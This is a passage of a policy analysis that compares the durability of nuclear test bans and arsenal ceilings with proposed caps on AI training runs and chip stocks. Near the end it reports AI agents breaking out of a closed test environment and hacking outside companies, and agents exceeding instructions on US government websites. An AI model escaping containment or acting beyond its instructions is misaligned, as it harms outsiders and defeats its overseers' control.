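| New START | No | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Yes ✗ | No ✓ | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ |
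| Correct predictions | | 6 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Some entries are matters of judgement. The INF Treaty counts as having a clear line because its limit was zero, though it ended in an argument about a missile's range. The 1958 moratorium counts as depending on others' arsenals because the Soviet Union was behind and wanted to catch up. Since 1996, by contrast, all five powers have had warheads they trust. The 1958 moratorium also counts as having no end date because the pledge that failed, the Soviet one, had none. "Many parties" means more than five.

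Five explanations are each right in eight of the 11 cases, but those scores overstate how well they work. Five of the cases fit almost any theory of why rules last, because the two lasting test bans have all seven features, START I and New START have none, and SALT II has only one. In the other six cases, no explanation is right more than three times, which is no better than tossing a coin.

### What ended each rule

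The reasons each limit ended are more informative than the scores. Stigma against testing was strong in 1961, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere anyway. Stigma may still make an American test politically difficult, and Kimball of the Arms Control Association expects substantial opposition from the public and Congress. But Lamberth and Scharre point out that governments have widely denounced chemical weapons, while global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. They attribute the difference to the greater value of nuclear weapons.

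They also argue that agreements work better with fewer parties, which contradicts the many-parties explanation. Most of the CTBT's 188 signatories have never had a nuclear weapon, so they can condemn a major power's test but can't respond by testing one themselves.

A clear line makes secret cheating harder but does not stop a government from openly leaving an agreement. Battleships, missile silos and atmospheric explosions were easy to see, and the limits on them lapsed anyway. Bans on events can also have unclear lines. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons was stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. It took effect only in 1990.

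The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban can fail without a clear line. It forbids germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful purpose, so the same culture can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. It also has no routine inspections. When anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The convention had stigma, wide membership and permanence, but these did not restrain the Soviet Union. That is strong evidence against relying on them, and against judging a ban by the age of its text.

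Missile defence did not directly end any of the offensive ceilings. Russia stayed in START I even after the ABM Treaty ended, and missile defence does not explain why some limits lasted twice as long as others.

The easy-substitute explanation scores lowest because substitutes can either help a limit last or weaken it. Underground testing made the 1963 ban tolerable, and simulation has done the same for the present halt. But when navies built cruisers instead of battleships, and missile forces added warheads instead of silos, the original limits became less useful to everyone. A broader version, that governments keep a rule while they can do without what it forbids, fits much better. It covers the ABM Treaty, since for most of the treaty's life neither side knew how to build an effective missile defence.

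The broader version can become circular if the only sign that a weapon mattered is that a government later broke the rule. The evidence therefore has to come from before the break, as it does in several cases. In 1958, American scientists foresaw the lead that gave the Soviet Union a motive to resume testing. In 1988, the American defence secretary acknowledged that other weapons could replace the INF missiles. In 2007, before the first suspect flights reported by American officials, Russia's defence minister said that Russia wanted those missiles back.

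SALT II is the best test of these explanations. Reagan disliked the treaty, it had no legal force, and he believed the Soviet Union was violating it. All of this was true in 1985, when he kept to the limits, and still true in late 1986, when he broke them. By then, however, the agreed end date had passed, and staying within the limits had begun to require the United States to give up weapons. The unratified ceiling had lasted more than twice as long as the 1958 testing moratorium, which is hard to explain if bans on events such as tests are inherently stronger than ceilings.

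### Treaties that governments meant to end

Many treaties are written to end on a set date. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter on how governments design agreements, drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. One team recorded the problems each agreement faced and another recorded its provisions, so that knowing one would not bias the record of the other. Most had an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones.

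An end date can protect governments if an agreement turns out badly. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that governments use end dates more when they are less sure how an agreement will turn out. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of coffee. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow. The two sides agreed on quotas that would expire. Cooperation lasted because later agreements could change the quotas, and by 1983 they had cut Brazil's share from 39.2 per cent to 30.8 per cent.

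START I and New START followed the same pattern, with a lower limit replacing a higher one, until New START expired in 2026 and its parties did not renew the limits. An expiry date need not end a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

The coffee example comes from a dispute about how to measure durability. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* uses survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, and finds that American treaties outlast executive agreements, which a president can make without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Koremenos objects that the method counts a planned expiry as a death. Comparing New START's 15 years directly with the INF Treaty's 31 makes the same mistake.

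Leaving out the end date is not a simple remedy either. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. Koremenos adds that governments may accept a permanent treaty because it requires little of them. An easily accepted rule can therefore explain both why a treaty has no end date and why it lasts.

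*The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis (Budlong 2021), compared 29 agreements that took effect and counted those lasting more than 24 years as long. Long agreements tended to include a nuclear-armed state. Agreements with a body for settling disputes and no verification also tended to be long. Governments mostly ask for inspections when a limit requires them to give something up, so this pattern does not mean that inspections shorten treaties. Most of the agreements that did not fit the pattern were too young to have reached 24 years. The study also counted agreements with a successor as still in force and did not control for end dates, so it can't show whether New START's design was at fault.

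*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) is more useful because some of the 22 agreements it covers limited national forces and others did not. Lippert scored each agreement from 0 to 1, mainly by how long it lasted and whether its parties went to war. The study includes the INF Treaty, which banned missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones.

| Agreements in Lippert's study | Number | Fully successful | Average score |
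|---|---|---|---|
| With numerical limits on national forces | 9 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Without such limits | 13 | 10 | 0.80 |

If limits made no difference, a gap in full successes at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Lippert identifies a more specific combination of features that leads to failure: national limits between rival great powers, with no demilitarised zone and no outside body to run the agreement. The INF Treaty and the London naval treaties both failed this way. This gives some support to the idea that ceilings are fragile. But most of the agreements without limits kept forces out of a small area such as an island or a ceasefire line, which restricts a great power much less than a limit on its whole arsenal. Also, three ceasefire agreements with identical features, in Kosovo, Georgia and Ukraine, had different outcomes.

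### How far the cases can carry a conclusion

The historical record is small. The database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used contains 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, and few of them restrained the main weapons of rival great powers. The table above compares seven explanations across 11 cases, several of which are agreements between the same two governments.

Broader political conditions also affected both the testing halt and the ceilings. The halt began as the Cold War ended, when the United States and Russia were also cutting their arsenals. The ceilings later ended amid new hostility and American doubts about treaties in general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), the first Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty as well as the INF Treaty. Open Skies allowed unarmed observation flights over other members' territory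 but set no limit on weapons, so problems specific to ceilings can't explain the American exit.

States also tend to agree to rules that already suit them. The United States has tested more than all other countries together, and a halt preserves that lead. So its long restraint is weak evidence of whether the same rule would restrain a state that badly needed a new warhead.

The halt's record is also too short to show that it is safe. If the chance of its ending were 3 per cent every year, it would still have a 40 per cent chance of lasting 30 years (0.97³⁰), so its survival for three decades is weak evidence against a risk of that size. At that rate, it would be more likely to end within the next 30 years than to survive them. The INF and ABM treaties also looked solid for decades before they ended.

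An open test by another major power would strain the halt most. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led the other to respond in kind. War is a harsher setting than peacetime testing, but Russia has already said it would respond to an American test.

### Low cost, other states' arsenals and end dates

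The best-supported explanation is that the five powers could do without testing. It explains why the 1963 treaty succeeded and the moratorium collapsed two years earlier, although both concerned testing. It also explains why governments kept some ceilings for years and then dropped them. It does not explain any general difference between event bans and ceilings, since either can require governments to give up a little or a lot.

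A test ban depends less on other states' arsenals than a ceiling does, and this explains more of that difference. A ceiling can become harder for a government to accept when a rival builds more weapons, even if the government's own forces and plans haven't changed. Each new Chinese silo gives American planners a reason to want more than 1,550 warheads, but it does not make American warheads less reliable or create a need to test them. China's medium-range missiles put similar pressure on the INF Treaty. The ABM Treaty was also vulnerable to changes in other states' missile forces, and it survived until the United States took the threat from smaller powers seriously. A testing halt would also become harder to accept if a rival gained a much better warhead by testing.

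End dates explain when START I and New START stopped binding their parties, and probably why New START ended in 2026 rather than later. They explain little about actual restraint, which continued for more than eight years after SALT I expired. A clear line between what is allowed and what is banned helped somewhat to prevent hidden violations, but governments ended most of these rules openly.

If a president ordered a nuclear explosion while the weapons laboratories still certified the stockpile and no new design required a test, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that the halt has lasted because the military gives up almost nothing by not testing. It would mean that the political value of an explosion was enough to end the halt even when the military had little need to test.

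## How durable a ban on large AI training runs would be

The five major nuclear powers have gone thirty years without an acknowledged test mainly because they could do without one. AI developers would find it harder to do without large training runs, which have produced most of their strongest models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group, has published the most detailed plan for banning such runs. The institute expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that could last decades.

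### Two thresholds

The draft would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The parties could change both thresholds later.

The upper limit is low enough that it would be illegal to repeat the training of two models released in 2025, though both could stay in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

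How long a run takes depends on the number of chips. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so

time in seconds = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A thousand chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
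|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The table shows why that seemed safe. It also shows that a company with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in a working day, so an inspector who visited once a month would learn of it too late to stop it. By contrast, the United States would need at least two years to prepare a useful nuclear test.

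A forbidden run would also cost a tiny fraction of what a nuclear test costs. It would take about 700,000 hours of chip time, or $1.4 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

### What developers could do without large runs

Under the draft, companies could keep selling and running their existing models and could train specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars. Existing models would serve the same purpose that simulation serves for the nuclear powers. The better those models are when a ban begins, the less a government gives up by accepting it.

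Developers can also improve an existing model without repeating pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. They can let the model reason for longer before it answers, fine-tune it on a small set of chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The gains can be large. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, predict text about equally well but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on a capability index that OpenAI's rival Anthropic uses internally. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to models trained to reason.

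Such gains would make a ban easier to accept, as underground testing did for the 1963 test ban. That treaty still reduced fallout. A cap on training runs, however, is meant to limit capability, so it would only delay developers if they could reach the same capability another way.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Their treaty would prohibit work on better general-purpose algorithms, and inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. These measures would block much of the algorithmic progress that could substitute for larger runs, but they would also make the ban far harder to maintain. If the nuclear record is a guide, the stricter version would achieve more, but governments would abandon it sooner.

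A rule on training may also stop being enough if existing models become too capable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, or can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use too. Their draft dates from 2025, and AI now speeds up its own development considerably.

### A rival's progress

A company loses customers when a competitor trains a better AI model, and a government may fear losing a military advantage, whereas a foreign nuclear test does not make American warheads work any less well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone,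 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Although a cap on training runs bans an event, as a nuclear test ban does, it has the weakness that made arsenal ceilings fragile. One government can find the cap intolerable because of what another is doing, or might be doing in secret.

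The United States and China might also disagree about which of them a freeze favours. American companies could keep using models trained far above the limit, while Chinese companies could not legally train their own equivalents, which China might resent. But Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages of their plan, since Chinese developers could keep catching up by cheaper methods while American developers made no progress.

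The draft treaty has no fixed expiry date, which would help it stay formally in force. It would end when conditions had changed enough, for example when researchers had solved problems of AI control reliably for years. No nuclear agreement in the record had a condition like this for ending, and governments could easily disagree about whether it had been met.

### Where one run ends and another begins

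A cap needs a rule for deciding which operations belong to the same run. Without one, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, save it, and then start a "new" run from the saved copy with another 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Neither run would break the limit, but the finished model would have received 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Counting all the training a model has ever received would solve this, but inspectors would then need its full training history, including any work by other companies.

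The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of a finished model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Within that limit, someone could still legally train DeepSeek-R1 further, even though it is already over the main limit. Splitting a run among several companies or countries creates what Daley calls an accounting and attribution problem. Each participant might have stayed below the threshold, and a government would have to work out that they were building one model.

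Reinforcement learning also makes monitoring harder. Under the draft, monitors would first check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. In reinforcement learning, chips do both. The model has to produce thousands of attempts before training can reward the good ones, so much of the work looks like answering customers.

A seismic station in Kazakhstan can record an explosion in China without Chinese permission, but no sensor can do the same for a training run. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, but the same building may be used to serve customers, do permitted research or work for the military. Monitors would probably need records of how the chips were used. Daley points out that they could also learn from these records how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. A training run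 is therefore harder to judge than a large nuclear explosion, and is more like the disputed experiments at Novaya Zemlya.

### How a fixed cap loses force

A 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy today as it did in 1974, when negotiators chose that limit for underground tests. Developers, however, keep finding ways to do more with each FLOP. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If *g* is the yearly gain and *t* the number of years, the cap is eventually worth

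10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ

in FLOP at the starting level of efficiency. With *g* = 3, a legal run after three years would be worth 2.7 × 10²⁵, or 27 times the original limit. The last row below assumes that developers fit two years of such progress into every year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Worth of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years | Time until a legal run is worth DeepSeek-R1's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
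| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| 9 times | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 7½ months |

To keep the cap equally strict at the middle rate, governments would have to divide it by three every year. The cap would fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years and to 10²², the draft's lower threshold, after a little more than four. Sixteen chips can do that much computation in 18 days, so the number of chips allowed outside monitored buildings would have to shrink too. Eventually the rule would have to cover home computers, a step Scher and colleagues would consider wrong even if it were possible. Every reduction would also give an unhappy party a chance to refuse, much as the expiry of New START did.

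The threefold rate may be too high for runs below a cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help substantially only in large runs and do little, or even harm, in small ones. His invented example is a technique that saves a tenth of the computing at 10²⁰ FLOP but is equivalent to having four times as much computing at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers who could not make large runs would miss some of these gains, and restrictions on research would slow the rest. However, the threefold rate is an average, and progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven on its own.

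Progress also seems to have sped up since that estimate. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, equivalent on average to choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations (*e*⁰·⁹⁹). According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 2.1 continuations.

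*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Both bigger runs and better methods lower the loss, so this does not mean efficiency is growing seven times as fast.

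The acceleration may not last, either. A commenter on *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the acceleration is mostly a delayed catch-up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability measures show no such break in the trend. But METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Basing a treaty on an assumed threefold yearly gain would now be a considerable risk.

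### A limit on loss instead of FLOP

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes limits based on loss instead of computing power. Developers would use loss as a common measure for safety standards and agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A more efficient training method would let a company reach a lower loss without exceeding a limit on computing power, but it would bring the company to a loss limit sooner. Tenobrus, an online commentator quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers loss to computing power for this reason.

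In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the company's behalf that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. If developers capped only pretraining, they would put their effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not comparable to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. A common test could make the losses comparable if the companies kept it out of their training data.

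A FLOP cap can count reinforcement learning, but it becomes looser as training methods improve. A loss limit avoids that loosening but misses reinforcement learning. A treaty could use both, though that would give the parties more measurements to argue about.

### Fear of AI and the lack of fallout

AI arouses some of the feeling that drove the campaign against nuclear tests. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. These figures reflect the views of committed signatories and specialists more than those of voters.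 Even majority support among the American public did not keep the testing moratorium from ending in 1961.

Nuclear tests left strontium-90 in children's teeth, whereas a training run leaves no trace in anybody's body, and few people would notice whether it used 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP. The public also had to give up nothing under a test ban, but many people want the better products that larger training runs bring.

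The nearest thing to fallout from AI so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment during an internal test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, along with four other services. Like Castle Bravo, the test affected outsiders who had not agreed to it. The incident alarmed the industry and, together with similar incidents at other companies, increased the pressure for regulation. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet. An event like that might create a lasting stigma, though the stigma could attach to careless testing or to AI in general rather than to large training runs.

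### What OpenAI and Anthropic halted in 2026

The Hugging Face attack led to the first of several pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. Smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

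OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents exceeded their instructions while acting on American government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It has since resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

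In his September essay, Amodei called for a slower pace but said this did not mean halting training. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to help companies coordinate limits, and the United States to seek an understanding with China. He went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation that included limits on AI that improves itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, though no incident had prompted the delay.

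| Company | What it halted | How long | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and for the largest run more evidence that models behave as intended |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its latest models | No length set in advance | Confidence in additional safeguards |
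| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfactory progress on security and on the model's alignment with human intentions |

Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the field before using that model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

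These halts set the companies back. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, and OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, which suggests investors did not mind, though they may have had other reasons to buy.

The pauses are weak evidence that a ban would last. Each company chose its own terms and decided when it had met them. The pauses also covered different kinds of training, with OpenAI's summer pause applying to reinforcement learning and Anthropic's delay to pretraining. The separate pledges of 1958 had a similar defect and lasted almost three years. Companies can also drop their promises quickly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause if its models' capabilities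 outran its ability to control them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the whole field will have to coordinate, and that his company will act alone in the meantime.

### Whether governments would keep the ban

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but many people without one agree with him. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist.

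Daley adds a strategic objection. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. A government has no comparable reason to accept restraint on AI if it believes that the first country to build a far superior system will stay ahead permanently, an advantage that better warheads never offered the nuclear powers.

Supporters of a ban can make a strong reply that a training run might produce a system its own makers cannot control, whereas a nuclear test poses little danger to the country that conducts it. A government that believed this would not want to do the run, whatever its rivals did, and would give up little by keeping the ban. OpenAI stopped training twice because of what its own agents had done, which suggests that such fears can change behaviour, at least for weeks.

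A treaty would require leaders in both Washington and Beijing, and their successors, to hold that belief. They would also have to consider their own run more dangerous than a rival's secret one. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may one day weigh these two risks and consider abandoning the agreement. Trump thinks the fears are overblown. As things stand, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would probably end as the 1958 moratorium did, with one side resuming within a few years because it thought it was falling behind.

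### A large run as a warning sign

Daley suggests an agreement less demanding than a ban. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it, but they could make the run as large as they liked. Only a secret run would break the rule. A large run needs chips, electricity and coordination, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished, and a rival would have time to react. Both countries might want this if they expected the race to continue and neither thought that a short lead would become permanent. A country that was ahead and did think so would prefer to train in secret.

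Such a rule would be more likely to last than a ban, because the parties would give up only some secrecy. But it would be less useful to anyone who believes the run itself is dangerous. Monitors would also need evidence quickly, because if they discover a run only after its developer has copied the model, it is too late to warn anyone. Daley therefore wants chips to report on their use throughout training, with agreed penalties such as extra inspections or a loss of market access.

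The threshold would still become outdated as methods improved, and Daley does not regard training runs as a permanent measure of capability. A country could gain new abilities by letting existing models reason for longer, which would not require a run it had to declare. But lowering the threshold for declarations would add paperwork and expose more secrets without prohibiting any runs, whereas a lower threshold for a ban would prohibit runs that were allowed the year before.

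## How durable a ceiling on AI hardware would be

A large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Several proposals therefore limit or track the chips instead of the training. These rules resemble limits on warheads and missiles, so they may end for the same reasons the nuclear ceilings did.

### What the proposals would limit

A hardware ceiling has to cover many models of chip, so negotiators would probably count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed as a given stock of chips. A limit on each company can still allow a country a large total, because twenty companies with 100,000 chips each would have two million between them.

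A halt to AI chip production would freeze the world's stock at its present size. Countries would not have to negotiate a limit for each country, and there would be no new chips to smuggle. But the world would lose the benefits that new chips could have brought to medicine, science and business.

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would in effect require chips to be registered and monitored, without capping the total. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, applies only outside monitored buildings, so a company could own a million chips if it kept them all inside such buildings. Authorities would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check how they were used.

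*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries that regulate advanced AI and accept international monitoring be allowed to import the best chips. The plan also sets no limit on the total amount of AI hardware. It would begin with an identification number for each chip and a central registry.

The difference between a ceiling and a register matters most when an agreement collapses. A country with 100,000 registered chips could start a forbidden training run the same day, while one that had kept to a low ceiling would first have to make or buy more chips, which would give its rivals time to respond.

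### From chips to FLOP

At the H100's 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a year of 31.5 million seconds gives

FLOP per year = number of chips × 1.3 × 10²²

A ceiling of 100,000 chips therefore permits about 10²⁷ FLOP a year. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column below assumes that every chip works on a single run.

| H100 chips held | Useful FLOP a year | Time to train a model of GPT-4's size |
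|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10²⁴ | 20 years |
| 1,600 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 14 hours |

A country with 100,000 chips could, within a year, carry out a training run more than a thousand times larger than the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run at the cap to take a full year, the ceiling would have to be about 80 chips, which no country with an AI industry would accept. A ceiling high enough for governments to accept would limit the very largest runs, but it could not replace a rule on how the chips are used.

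### How many H100s a newer chip is worth

The count also depends on how negotiators measure speed. AI chips can calculate with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 binary digits (bits). Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them each second. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Suppose, using invented round figures, that a newer chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers, 4 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 8 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers.

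| Precision for the newer chip | Precision for the H100 | H100-equivalents per newer chip | Newer chips allowed under a ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 2 | 50,000 |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 4 | 25,000 |
| 4-bit (its fastest) | 8-bit (its fastest) | 4 | 25,000 |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 8 | 12,500 |

The same 50,000 chips could count as 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 H100s, depending on the precision used to compare their speeds. A country that owned many of them would want to use 16-bit speeds, which give the lowest count, and a rival with older chips would want to use 4-bit speeds. The fairest figure depends on how developers train their models, which can change. If they learned to train with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, each of the newer chips would do four times as much work, but the country's official total might not change.

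New START's counting rule for bombers was just as crude, but the United States and Russia could keep it for 15 years because bombers changed little in that time. Chip makers release new designs every year or two, and governments would have to argue again over how to count each one.

### Chinese factories and rented chips abroad

New START limited the United States and Russia while China, which was not a party, built missile silos. A ceiling on American and Chinese chips would include the two leading AI powers, but many data centres are in other countries, and a developer can use a chip without owning it or being near it. Suppose a Singaporean company owns 10,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in Shanghai. The chips would count towards Malaysia's total if the treaty went by location, Singapore's if it went by ownership, and China's if it went by use. A treaty would have to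 choose one of these rules, and companies would then arrange their business around it.

This already happens under American export controls. Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department placed Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations under trade restrictions on 23 November. A week earlier, the department had closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres.

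China also makes its own chips. The most advanced American chip it can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it wants to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chip makers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has an interest in presenting American policy as a success, and Rhodium Group considers the pace of Chinese production very uncertain. As China makes more of its own chips, a ceiling would have to rely less on records from Nvidia and its suppliers and more on inspectors in Chinese factories.

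### Better software as an offset

Missile defence helped to undermine the nuclear ceilings because it changed what a fixed number of warheads could achieve. More efficient software would do the same to a fixed number of chips. If *N* is the number of chips and *e* the efficiency of the software, two countries are equal when

*N*₁ × *e*₁ = *N*₂ × *e*₂

Suppose two countries each have 100,000 chips, the most the limit allows, and one is a year behind in software. If efficiency triples each year, the lagging country has the equivalent of only about 33,000 of its rival's chips. It would need 300,000 chips, three times the limit, to catch up through hardware alone.

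Software could strain a ceiling on AI hardware more than missile defence strained the ceilings on nuclear arsenals. The United States needed years to build and test its interceptors, and Russia could watch much of the work. A company can improve its training methods in weeks and tell nobody, so a cautious government would have to guess how far ahead its rival was and might assume the worst. But software is far easier to copy than a missile defence. A country can steal a method, hire people who know it, or train its models on the answers of better ones. A country that fell behind would therefore have ways to catch up without breaking the ceiling.

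### A freeze at six to one

Rhodium Group compares all the computing capacity installed in the United States with the capacity available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It starts from a roughly sixfold American lead and estimates how two American policies would change that lead. The first would let Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The second would end smuggling and unregulated renting, and withdraw American licences for the H200 chip.

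| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to China through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

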